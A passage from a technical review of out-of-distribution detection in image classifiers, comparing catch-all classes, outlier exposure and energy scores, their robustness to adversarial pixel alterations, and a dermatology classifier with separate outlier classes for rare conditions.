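That does not hold for s2. The blurred cat's 0.9 and the pickup's 0.2 correspond to r of 9 and 0.25 if λ is 1. With λ at 0.1, s2 would be 0.40 for the cat and 0.68 for the pickup, which reverses their order. Anyone who scores by s2 or s3 therefore has to choose λ with some care, even in theory. If λ is left out of the loss and every picture counts equally, its value is in effect the ratio of outliers to familiar images. The 100,000 outliers that Thulasidasan and colleagues added to 50,000 familiar images give a λ of 2.

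Energy-based detection, another common method, turns out to be equivalent to s1. The energy of a picture is −ln Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k are the logits of the known classes, so it keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. Training pushes the energy below a margin m_in for familiar images and above a higher margin m_out for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal result is

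−energy = p(in|x) · (m_out − m_in) − m_out

With margins of −25 and −7, for example, the negative energy rises linearly with p(in|x), from 7 for a picture that is certainly an outlier to 25 for one that is certainly familiar, so both scores rank pictures in the same order.

Other work supports the core of this result. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives the ratio r as the optimal score, meaning that no other score catches more outliers at the same rate of false alarms. The derivation uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about tests that choose between two distributions. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that any strictly increasing function of r has the best possible AUROC, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) argues independently that a binary classifier is enough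 to estimate r.

The discriminator is optimal only for the outlier distribution used in training. Images of house numbers or pickup trucks have their own density, so a ratio computed with the density of other photographs may not rank them well. In the extreme case where the training outliers are uniform noise, their density is the same everywhere, and the ideal discriminator ranks images only by their density under the distribution of familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such a discriminator for CIFAR-10. It separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

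The equivalence also assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the ideal solution, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be infinitely slow. They trained some CIFAR-10 networks with a catch-all class, and others with a binary discriminator that shared all but its last layer with the classifier. Both should estimate the same p(in|x). On new pictures from the source of the training outliers, both had an average AUROC above 99.9% over five runs. On CIFAR-100, the catch-all class had 78.0% and the discriminator 67.8%, with standard deviations of only about one point. Training makes the two detectors agree near the outliers, but they can still differ a great deal elsewhere.

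### Near and far images

The main experiment used a Wide ResNet 40-2, a 40-layer network twice the usual width. Bitterwolf and colleagues took the outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, and shrank them to 32×32 pixels. They used λ = 1 and trained the outlier exposure network from scratch on the same schedule. Both methods therefore had the same outliers and the same amount of training, unlike in Thulasidasan and colleagues' comparison.

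The table gives FPR95, which here means the percentage of OOD images missed when the threshold keeps 95% of familiar ones. The plain classifier was trained without outliers and uses the maximum-softmax score.

| Known classes | Detector | SVHN | Other CIFAR set | Average over all unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain classifier | 47.87 | 60.43 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Catch-all class, s1 | 2.36 | 72.00 | 18.83 |
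| CIFAR-10 | Catch-all class, s2 | 7.51 | 55.16 | 16.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Catch-all class, s3 | 7.69 | 55.19 | 16.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 9.58 | 54.05 | 15.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain classifier | 75.50 | 80.55 | 67.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Catch-all class, s1 | 11.58 | 93.94 | 31.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Catch-all class, s2 | 37.06 | 84.50 | 33.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Catch-all class, s3 | 37.27 | 84.51 | 33.36 |
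| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 47.36 | 84.64 | 35.03 |

With the s1 score, the catch-all class detects house numbers (SVHN) very well, but on images similar to the training data it does worse than a network with no outlier training. The CIFAR-100 network misses 93.94% of CIFAR-10 images, which is barely better than chance at this threshold. The pattern held across five runs with s1. On average, the CIFAR-10 networks missed 3.86% of SVHN and 73.03% of CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 networks missed 11.88% of SVHN and 93.85% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the known classes did not suffer. In the main run it was 95.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.16% for the plain classifier.

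This weakness is hard to see in the averages because s1 catches every image in three of the unseen sets, which are classroom scenes and two kinds of artificial noise. On CIFAR-100, s1 has the best average in the table, although it misses almost every image from CIFAR-10.

One likely cause is that the network learned to recognise where a picture came from as well as what it shows. OpenImages has nine million everyday photographs, which must include many cats and trucks, yet s1 missed only 0.05% of new pictures from it. The two CIFAR sets share a source, so a detector that relies on the look of CIFAR pictures will accept both. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme form of this problem. If the outliers are shrunk by a different method from the familiar images, the network can separate the two perfectly by that difference and learns nothing that carries over to other images.

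*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a related side effect. Outlier exposure with ImageNet pictures lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known-class pictures whose style or quality had changed.

### What s2 gains and gives up

Multiplying by m helps with near images because the classifier usually gives them lower confidence than familiar ones. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier, which uses only this signal, has an AUROC of 89.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.6% for s1. The product, s2, reaches 90.5%. Images that the classifier confidently mislabels, such as the pickup truck, are still accepted as familiar, but these results suggest they are a minority.

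However, s2 also lowers the scores of familiar pictures that are hard to classify. The threshold has to drop to keep 95% of familiar images, so more house numbers pass as familiar. The share of SVHN house numbers missed rises by about five percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the network classifies 95% of test pictures correctly, and by about 25 points on CIFAR-100, where accuracy is only about 78%.

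Whether s2 is better than s1 depends on the unseen images. If they are a mixture of SVHN and the other CIFAR set, the figures in the table imply that the CIFAR-10 network misses fewer images with s2 unless SVHN makes up more than about 77% of the mixture. For the CIFAR-100 network, s1 is better once SVHN's share passes 27%. Even with s2, the CIFAR-100 network misses more CIFAR-10 images than the plain classifier does, 84.50% against 80.55%.

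The weight λ also matters in practice. When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied it for CIFAR-100 networks scored by s3, the networks missed 67.39% of SVHN images with λ at 0.1, 37.27% at 1 and 35.34% at 2. The researchers consider 1 a sensible default. On CIFAR-10, the average over all unseen sets hardly changed.

A user might also want warnings about familiar pictures that the network is likely to misclassify, in which case a low score for the blurred cat is not a fault. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for rejecting both unseen pictures and likely misclassifications. The rule uses the highest class probability and the density ratio, as s2 does, but doesn't simply multiply them.

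### Closer and more distant outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with outliers from Tiny Images, the withdrawn collection from which both CIFAR sets come. The CIFAR-10 network then missed 24.75% of CIFAR-100 images with s1 and 24.13% with s2, compared with 72.00% and 55.16% when the outliers came from OpenImages. Changing the outliers therefore reduced misses on near images much more than changing the score did, and it almost removed the difference between the scores. When the outliers share a source with both CIFAR sets, the network can no longer treat signs of that source as evidence that a CIFAR-100 picture is familiar. The test is also easier because Tiny Images is large enough to contain many pictures similar to those in CIFAR-100, even though Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded the CIFAR images themselves.

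The improvement did not extend to CIFAR-100 as the known set, where s1 missed 81.61% of CIFAR-10 and s2 missed 79.50%, close to the plain classifier's 81.97%. The s1 score also missed more house numbers than it did with OpenImages, 35.73% instead of 11.58%.

Another experiment used SVHN as the training outliers, as Lee and colleagues had done. The table averages the results over the other unseen sets.

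| Known classes | Detector | OOD images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Catch-all class, s1 | 54.31 | 83.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Catch-all class, s2 | 62.98 | 89.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 63.73 | 88.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | Catch-all class, s1 | 77.16 | 66.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Catch-all class, s2 | 74.53 | 77.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 73.89 | 78.86 |

All the detectors recognised new house numbers almost perfectly, but on everything else they did much worse than networks trained with more varied outliers. The drop was still far smaller than in Lee and colleagues' test, where the extra class had an AUROC of about 5% on scenes. Here, with CIFAR-10 as the known set, s1 had an AUROC of 89.4% on classroom scenes. This suggests that the earlier result depended a good deal on the particular network and training, as well as on the narrow outliers.

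Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that adding the classifier's confidence helps in most cases when the training outliers differ this much from the unseen images. In their CIFAR-10 results with a catch-all class, s1 misses fewer unseen images, but s2 has the higher AUROC. Uniform noise accounts for most of the difference in AUROC. Both scores let nearly all the noise through at the 95% threshold, but s1 also ranks it almost level with familiar images.

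The evidence for s2 is clearer on CIFAR-100, and clearer still for the network with a binary discriminator. On CIFAR-10, using the discriminator's output alone missed 72.95% of unseen images, and multiplying that output by the highest class probability reduced this to 46.27%.

When nothing is known about the unseen data, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as "the safest option". To score well under s2, a picture needs both a high p(in|x) and a confident class, so s2 depends less than s1 on the choice of outliers, and it still works on the euro coins, where s3 fails. They leave open whether s2 is fundamentally worse than s3 in some situations. The recommendation is about avoiding bad failures, since the three scores perform almost equally on average. Over the paper's five main combinations of known classes and outliers, which include a test on larger ImageNet pictures, the average share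 of images missed was 19.29% for s1, 19.58% for s2, 19.62% for s3 and 19.53% for outlier exposure. A plain classifier missed 60.83%.

### Later comparisons of the training losses

If the catch-all class and the energy loss have the same ideal ranking, swapping one for the other should change little. Ming, Fan and Li (2022) made this swap in *POEM* without changing how they chose outliers. For each epoch, their program draws one boundary from a range of plausible boundaries between familiar images and outliers, then trains on the 50,000 outliers closest to it from a pool of 400,000.

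With a catch-all class and its cross-entropy loss, the CIFAR-100 network missed an average of 17.11% of the images in six unseen sets. With the energy loss it missed 15.14%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 2.81% and 2.54%. Over five runs, the energy version had standard deviations of 1.16 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 gap is well within the variation between runs. The choice of outliers mattered slightly more. An older method that also trains a catch-all class but picks its outliers greedily by the network's current confidence missed 19.96% on CIFAR-100. The six sets did not include the other CIFAR set, so the experiment did not test the near images on which s1 did so badly.

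A more recent comparison does include near images. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with ImageNet pictures as outliers and tested them on the *OpenOOD v1.5* groups. The table gives the average percentage of OOD images the networks missed. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Known classes | Group | Outlier exposure | Extra outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|
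| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84 | 22.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.13 | 14.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73 | 30.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.82 | 51.10 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.55 | 51.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.18 | 34.30 |

The two methods stay within four points of each other, and neither is always better. This fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding that the methods perform similarly under matched training. The low figures for near images need some caution because one of the two near sets for the CIFAR networks is TinyImageNet, and the training outliers are also shrunken ImageNet pictures, though of other classes. If the network caught every TinyImageNet picture, an average miss rate of 30.49% would mean it missed about 61% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

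Wan and colleagues object to evenly spread probabilities on theoretical grounds. A school bus has more in common with a truck than with a cat, and a target of 1/K for every class teaches the network to ignore such similarities. They instead use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, so a bus can still get a slightly higher probability for "truck" than for "cat". For CIFAR-100, this reduced the misses on the far group from 54.82% to 46.12%, but on the near group only from 30.73% to 30.09%. The result is consistent with the equivalence, which describes the ideal outcome of the existing losses, but suggests that another target can work better in a real network.

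*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) appears to provide stronger evidence against the equivalence. Shah trained classifiers of apple-leaf diseases with 1,600 outliers and tested them on cars, textures and flowers. Classifiers with an extra class had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on all three, compared with 82.6% to 93.3% for outlier exposure and 93.8% to 95.2% for energy training.

But Shah trained the extra-class network on diseases and outliers together, starting from general ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods started with finished disease classifiers and introduced outliers only afterward. The extra-class network also used a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax. The comparison therefore shows how much the whole training procedure can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the extra class.

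*MARVEL* (2026) adds a separate two-way output to a network that already has a catch-all class, on the grounds that competition among the known classes influences where the catch-all boundary falls. This would not happen in an ideal network, where the catch-all probability depends only on p(in|x). It might happen in practice, but Bitterwolf and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a separate output to be better by itself. Their separate output ranked CIFAR-100 pictures worse than the catch-all class did, and about equally well once they multiplied each score by the class probabilities.

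One practical advantage of a separate output is that it can learn from familiar images that have no class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, Bitterwolf and colleagues' shared network used the rest to train its discriminator. It classified 86.65% of test images correctly and, when scored by s2, missed 29.70% of unseen images. Outlier exposure, which could use only the labelled tenth, classified 72.53% correctly and missed 86.41%.

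## Background classes when an attacker alters the input

The tests of catch-all classes so far have not included an attacker trying to deceive the detector. An attacker could take an image of a house number that the classifier would normally put in the catch-all class and alter it until the classifier labels it a truck. Attackers can also alter a familiar image so that the classifier puts it in the catch-all class. A system for reading traffic signs, for example, could then reject a genuine sign. Either kind of altered image can look unchanged to a person.

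Researchers usually measure an alteration by the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255, and researchers commonly allow each to change by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

Such small shifts matter because they can add up across many values. Suppose, as a simplification, that the 3,072 values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that the catch-all logit is their weighted sum, with each weight either 0.05 or −0.05. If every value moves by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction that lowers the logit, the total drop is 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8. In the cat-and-dog example, the house number's catch-all logit would fall from 3 to −1.8 and its catch-all probability from 86.7% to 5.0%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

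In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network and can work out which way to shift each pixel value. In one common kind of black-box attack, the attacker alters pictures to fool a different network and hopes that they fool the target too.

### Background classes from 5,000 pictures

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) ran white-box attacks on several CIFAR-10 classifiers, starting from images of things the classifiers had not been trained on. ODIN, a detection method that doesn't use an extra class, flagged more than 78% of the unmodified images in every unseen set. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, ODIN missed 81.6% of a set of internet photographs.

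The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training pictures as an attacker would and keep the correct labels. It worked much better against attacks that started from familiar pictures than against those that started from unfamiliar inputs. Attacks made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong class 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 pictures and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise.

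Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a background class and also applied adversarial training to it. They filled it with 5,000 pictures from one outlier set, to match the 5,000 in each CIFAR-10 class. In another experiment, they used four sets at once, each with its own background class. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class, so lower is better. An asterisk means the background class included training pictures from the same set. VOC12 is a collection of everyday photographs.

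| Background class trained on | Handwritten digits | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background class | 5.1 | 44.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 88.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 0* | 42.9 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 7.4* | 36.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| VOC12 | 5.1 | 15.8 | 32.2* | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Internet photographs | 6.6 | 39.1 | 54.5 | 0.9* | 42.3 |
| All four | 0* | 8.6* | 31.6* | 1.3* | 0 |

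A background class also gave some protection against altered images from sets other than its own, but unevenly. A background class of ImageNet pictures completely stopped attacks that started from noise, but only reduced the success rate of attacks on internet photographs from 46.3% to 34.7%. A background class of digits protected against little except altered digits. When the limit on alterations was 16 levels instead of 8, the classifier with the ImageNet background class still assigned 39.1% of altered ImageNet pictures and 84.8% of altered VOC12 pictures to the attacker's chosen class.

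These figures understate how many foreign pictures the classifiers accepted. If the attacker wanted "truck" and the classifier labeled the picture "ship", the attack counts as a failure even though the classifier accepted the picture. The classifier in the first row has no background class and so accepts every digit, but the attack's success rate is only 5.1%.

Sehwag and colleagues give the rejection rates for unmodified pictures only as a bar chart, from which they conclude that ImageNet and VOC12 generalize well to other sets. Adding a background class lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by at most 1% with one outlier set and 3.1% with all four. Adversarial training lowered accuracy more, from 95.1% for an ordinary network to 87.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design without a background class.

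All the background classes in this experiment came with adversarial training, so it can't show what an extra class does without it.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether their dustbin network would reject altered pictures of its own known classes. They had not trained it on any attacks. They made the altered pictures using a separate, ordinary network with different starting weights, so this was a black-box test. A classifier had labelled every picture correctly before it was altered.

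The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The dustbin class contained CIFAR-100 pictures and blends. The first two attacks are variants of the fast gradient sign method, which shifts pixel values in fixed steps, here by up to about 8 levels in total. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and Carlini–Wagner searches for a small change that produces a confident wrong answer.

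| Attack | Ordinary network, wrong | Dustbin network, right | Dustbin network, rejected | Dustbin network, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 63.84 | 29.50 | 45.11 | 25.39 |
| Fast gradient sign, repeated | 48.81 | 50.28 | 24.76 | 24.96 |
| DeepFool | 43.18 | 42.81 | 40.26 | 16.93 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57.50 | 39.00 | 39.50 | 21.50 |

The dustbin network cut wrong answers by roughly half or more, mostly by rejecting pictures. The choice of outliers also mattered here. A network whose dustbin class was trained on SVHN rejected none of the pictures from the two fast-gradient attacks and 7% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

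Whether a rejection counts as a success is open to dispute, because an altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on attacks against detectors, argues that familiar pictures with small alterations should count as in-distribution. On that view, many of the dustbin network's rejections are false alarms, which would help an attacker who wanted to block genuine pictures.

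The evidence on white-box attacks is weaker. Abbasi and colleagues moved images in the directions computed by each attack and found that the images entered the dustbin region more often than the region of a wrong class. They argue that an attacker would therefore need more steps or larger changes to get around the dustbin. But they don't report how often a complete attack succeeded, and an attacker who knows about the dustbin can search for a route that avoids it.

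### A dustbin filled only with attacked pictures

Abbasi and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network whose dustbin class contained only familiar pictures altered by the repeated fast gradient sign attack. It rejected 100% of new pictures altered by either fast-gradient attack in the table, but only 0.04% of unaltered SVHN house numbers, 0.82% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 15.90% of LSUN scenes.

They explain this by the rejected strip between the two crescents. An attack moves a picture just far enough to cross into another class, so attacked pictures lie only in such a strip, while pictures of house numbers lie outside it.

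The network may also have learned to recognise the marks left by one kind of attack, which an unaltered house number does not have. It rejected just 14.12% of the DeepFool pictures and 1.50% of the Carlini–Wagner ones, although these also tend to lie near class boundaries.

The same method worked much better for a handwritten-digit classifier, where the dustbin class rejected 80.75% of printed letters and 99.89% of greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The attack could change the digits by up to 20% of the brightness range, compared with 3% for CIFAR-10, and this larger limit may have spread the attacked images over more of the surrounding space. Training on attacked images can therefore help a network reject unfamiliar ones, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that they can't generally replace varied outliers.

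### Training on difficult outliers

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines adversarial training of a catch-all class with a rule for choosing its outliers. Before each epoch, the method draws N = 400,000 images from Tiny Images and sorts them from lowest to highest by the catch-all probability the current network gives them. The first images are the hardest, because the network mistakes them for familiar ones. The method skips the first qN images and trains on the next 100,000.

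With CIFAR-10 as the known set, q is 0.125, so the program skips the 50,000 hardest pictures and uses the next 100,000. With CIFAR-100, q is 0.5 and it skips 200,000. It skips them because Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, and labelling a picture of a frog K+1 would do harm. When Chen and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates, starting with the hardest pictures worked best.

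Training then minimises

L = E_familiar[−ln p_y(x)] + λ · E_outliers[max −ln p_{K+1}(x′)]

where x′ ranges over all permitted alterations of the outlier x, and λ is 1. In other words, the network has to recognise an outlier even after the alteration that hides it best. In practice a program searches for a bad alteration, and does so for only half of each batch, so that the network also learns from unaltered outliers. NTOM, the natural version, uses the same selection rule but leaves out the alterations.

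The selection rule makes sense because easy outliers carry little information. Good and poor detectors both reject pure static, so static doesn't help distinguish them. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case where the familiar data form a round cloud in d dimensions. In one setting, a robust detector needs on the order of d^(3/4) familiar examples without outliers, but only √d with well-chosen outliers. For a CIFAR picture, which has 3,072 values, that would be about 410 and 55 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

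The six unseen test sets include SVHN, textures and scenes. The table gives the average percentage of out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures that the networks miss when they accept 95% of familiar ones. "Corrupted" means the attacker makes 75 copies of a picture with effects such as blur and noise, then submits the one with the lowest catch-all probability. "Altered" means the attacker makes small changes to the pixels in a white-box attack.

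| Known classes | Training | Unmodified | Corrupted | Altered | Corrupted and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | NTOM | 1.87 | 30.58 | 99.90 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, random outliers | 2.65 | 42.28 | 44.31 | 65.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.21 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
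| CIFAR-100 | NTOM | 36.94 | 98.17 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, random outliers | 51.50 | 99.70 | 70.33 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |

Results for NTOM fill the gap that Sehwag and colleagues left. Without adversarial training, its catch-all class misses fewer than 2% of unmodified pictures but practically all of them once an attacker alters them. The AUROC on altered pictures was 1.22%, which means the network almost always scored them as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 pictures. Careful selection of outliers, of the kind that POEM later refined, does not prevent this. It does help when combined with adversarial training, cutting the misses on altered pictures from 44.31% to 20.55% for CIFAR-10.

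Even with ATOM, an attacker gets one in five altered pictures past the CIFAR-10 detector. The CIFAR-100 detector fails almost completely against corrupted copies, which it was not trained on. The corruption test is harsh because a picture counts as missed if any one of its 75 copies gets past the detector.

Chen and colleagues also retested the earlier background-class approach, which they call ROWL, a name taken from Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019), *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, it rejected about 75% of unmodified OOD pictures and 0.02% of altered ones. This seems to conflict with the low attack success rates in the first table of this section. One difference is that Chen and colleagues' attack only has to escape the catch-all class, whereas the earlier attacks had to reach a particular known class. The retest also used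 only unseen sets. In addition, ROWL has no adjustable threshold, and its AUROC implies that it flagged only about 1% of familiar pictures, where the other methods could flag 5%. This may explain some of the misses on unmodified pictures, but it hardly explains the 0.02% rejection rate on altered ones.

### Attacks in both directions

ATOM alters only the outliers during training, so an attacker can still push familiar pictures into its catch-all class, as Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO*. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) give a two-dimensional example in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that suggests this kind of training can make such attacks easier. When they altered only the outliers, the network drew its boundary more tightly around the familiar points, so a smaller push was enough to move one across it.

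Azizmalayeri and colleagues also retested existing defences on CIFAR-10 with alterations of up to 8 levels, and found that almost all of them did worse than guessing. Some earlier tests had allowed a shift of only one level, some had left the familiar pictures unaltered, and others had attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector's score. Any of these choices can make a detector look robust. Their own defence trains a separate output to tell familiar images from foreign ones, using features from a robust classifier and both real and generated outliers.

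*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) found that, on unmodified pictures, adversarial training makes a network's features less useful for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

HALO tries to reduce this drawback. Its training has separate terms for correct answers on unmodified pictures and for stable answers under alteration, so developers can adjust the balance. A third term uses pictures altered twice as much, labelled with the help of an ordinary network, to keep the safety margins from growing wider than necessary. Across the *OpenOOD* sets, HALO's AUROC was on average 3.15 points above that of the next best method on unmodified pictures, 6.79 points above when the attacker altered the OOD pictures, and 8.99 points above when the attacker altered the familiar ones. *RODEO* also reports a wide lead over earlier detectors under strong attacks. HALO's classifier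 outputs only the K known classes, so its gains are not evidence that a catch-all class has become safer.

Certified methods give a mathematical guarantee against every alteration up to a given size, but only for certain starting pictures. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose certified training covered familiar digits. Altered digits reached the attacker's chosen class 0.6% of the time, while altered ImageNet pictures reached it 72.1% of the time. Certified training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A CIFAR-10 network whose certified training allowed for shifts of 8 levels classified only 27.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

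Other certificates cover inputs from outside the classifier's known classes. The density-based method in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* gives guarantees for inputs close to random noise. When Chen and colleagues tested its CIFAR-10 version on photographs and house numbers, it failed to flag 3.39% of the unmodified pictures and 99.91% of the altered ones. They note that later work extended such guarantees to images from related classification tasks.

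## Several outlier classes in a classifier of skin conditions

Unseen inputs can also closely resemble the known classes. Dermatologists see a few common skin conditions and many rare ones, some of which look much like the common ones. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google tested whether a classifier could flag rare conditions that were absent from its training images. They gave it a separate outlier class for each rare condition in the training set, rather than one catch-all class, and used the total probability of those classes to flag unseen conditions.

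### Splitting up the rare conditions

Guha Roy and Ren (2022) report in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, a plain-language summary of the work, that hundreds of rare conditions together made up about 20% of cases in an earlier dermatology study. The researchers counted a condition as familiar if they had at least 100 samples of it, which gave 26 familiar conditions and 199 rare ones, some with a single sample. They divided the rare conditions into three non-overlapping groups.

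| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Samples of familiar conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Samples of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The 65 rare conditions in the test set therefore appear in neither the training set nor the validation set. The familiar and rare conditions also come from the same collection, so the network has little chance to tell them apart by differences in how images from different sources look. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR networks probably did use such differences with OpenImages.

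The training outliers are relevant but scarce. A rare condition has 16 training samples on average and a familiar one 341.

### One output per rare condition

The usual method would put all 1,111 rare samples into a single class, which Guha Roy and Ren call a reject bucket. That discards the diagnoses, which dermatology data already include. The new network keeps them and has 94 outputs, 26 for familiar conditions and 68 for rare ones, with one softmax over all of them. The researchers train it with what they call the hierarchical outlier detection loss, which for each picture has the form

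L = −ln p_y + λ · (−ln P_group)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct condition, P_group is the total probability of all conditions in its group, either familiar or rare (outlier), and λ is a weight. The first term rewards the exact diagnosis, and the second rewards the coarse choice between familiar and outlier.

An invented classifier with two familiar and three rare conditions shows how the warning works.

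| Picture | Eczema | Psoriasis | Rare A | Rare B | Rare C | Outlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Unseen condition | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The classifier has no output for the unseen condition, so it splits much of the probability among the three outlier classes for rare conditions. Eczema has the highest single probability, so a rule that picks the top class would label the picture as eczema. But the three outlier probabilities add up to 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 on their total flags the picture.

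The coarse term matters when the network gives a low probability to the true condition in a rare training picture. Suppose a picture of condition A gets the probabilities in the second row. The fine penalty is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and the coarse penalty is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If A still got 0.25 but B and C together got only 0.05 and the familiar conditions got 0.70, the fine penalty would stay at 1.39 and the coarse penalty would rise to 1.20. The loss penalizes mistaking A for eczema more than mistaking it for another rare condition, whereas ordinary cross-entropy over the same outputs penalizes both equally when A's probability is the same.

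Adding the outlier probabilities is equivalent to using a single catch-all logit of

ln(exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C))

This is always higher than the largest of the three logits, so a picture that strongly resembles any one rare condition can trigger the warning. The rejected pictures can lie in several separate parts of feature space, which in principle answers Dhamija and colleagues' objection to forcing all unknowns into one region. Using several outlier classes does not help with an unseen condition that looks more like eczema than like anything in those classes.

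Guha Roy and Ren also considered making two decisions in sequence, first whether a condition is familiar or an outlier, and then exactly which condition it is. They found this less effective, and suggest that the coarse decision can become a bottleneck for the fine one.

### Better than one class, but far from reliable

With the same pretraining, the hierarchical loss had an AUROC of 79.4%, compared with 75.6% for a single reject class. Guha Roy and Ren report that the hierarchical loss also outperformed other methods that train on outliers. Even so, about one time in five, a classifier trained with it rates a random image of a familiar condition as more likely to be unseen than a random image of an unseen condition.

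The researchers repeated the comparison with four kinds of pretraining, the training a network gets before it learns to classify skin conditions. ImageNet and BiT-L pretraining use large collections of labelled everyday pictures. SimCLR uses no labels and trains the network to match two altered copies of the same picture. MICLe extends this to different photographs of the same patient's condition.

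| Pretraining | Hierarchical loss, AUROC | One reject class, AUROC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | 79.4 | 75.6 | 3.8 |
| MICLe | 78.8 | 76.7 | 2.1 |
| SimCLR | 77.2 | 75.2 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | 77.0 | 74.7 | 2.3 |

The hierarchical loss does better in all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison would be. But the headline gain of 3.8 points is well above the other three. The comparisons also change both the number of outlier classes and the coarse penalty, so they can't show how much each contributes.

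The researchers also built an ensemble that combined different kinds of pretraining and included networks with both kinds of outlier class. It detected unseen conditions better and diagnosed familiar ones more accurately than an ensemble whose networks all had the same design and pretraining.

### What the mistakes cost

AUROC does not reflect whether the classifier diagnoses familiar conditions correctly, or how much harm a mistake does. The researchers therefore assigned a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 0 for correctly diagnosing a familiar condition or abstaining on a rare one, and 1 for a wrong diagnosis of either. Abstaining on a familiar condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient still needs further advice but has not been misled.

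These costs imply a rule for when to abstain. Let s be the outlier total and m the highest probability of a familiar condition, and suppose that both are accurate. A diagnosis is wrong with probability 1 − m, so that is its expected cost. Abstaining has an expected cost of 0.5 · (1 − s). Abstaining is therefore cheaper whenever

m < (1 + s) / 2

For the eczema picture in the example, the expected penalty is 0.20 for a diagnosis and 0.46 for abstaining. For the unseen condition, it is 0.70 for a diagnosis and 0.20 for abstaining. If a picture gets 0.48 for eczema, 0.47 for psoriasis and 0.05 for the outlier classes, the expected penalty is 0.52 for a diagnosis and 0.475 for abstaining, so the classifier should abstain. An alarm based only on the outlier total would miss this case because the total is low.

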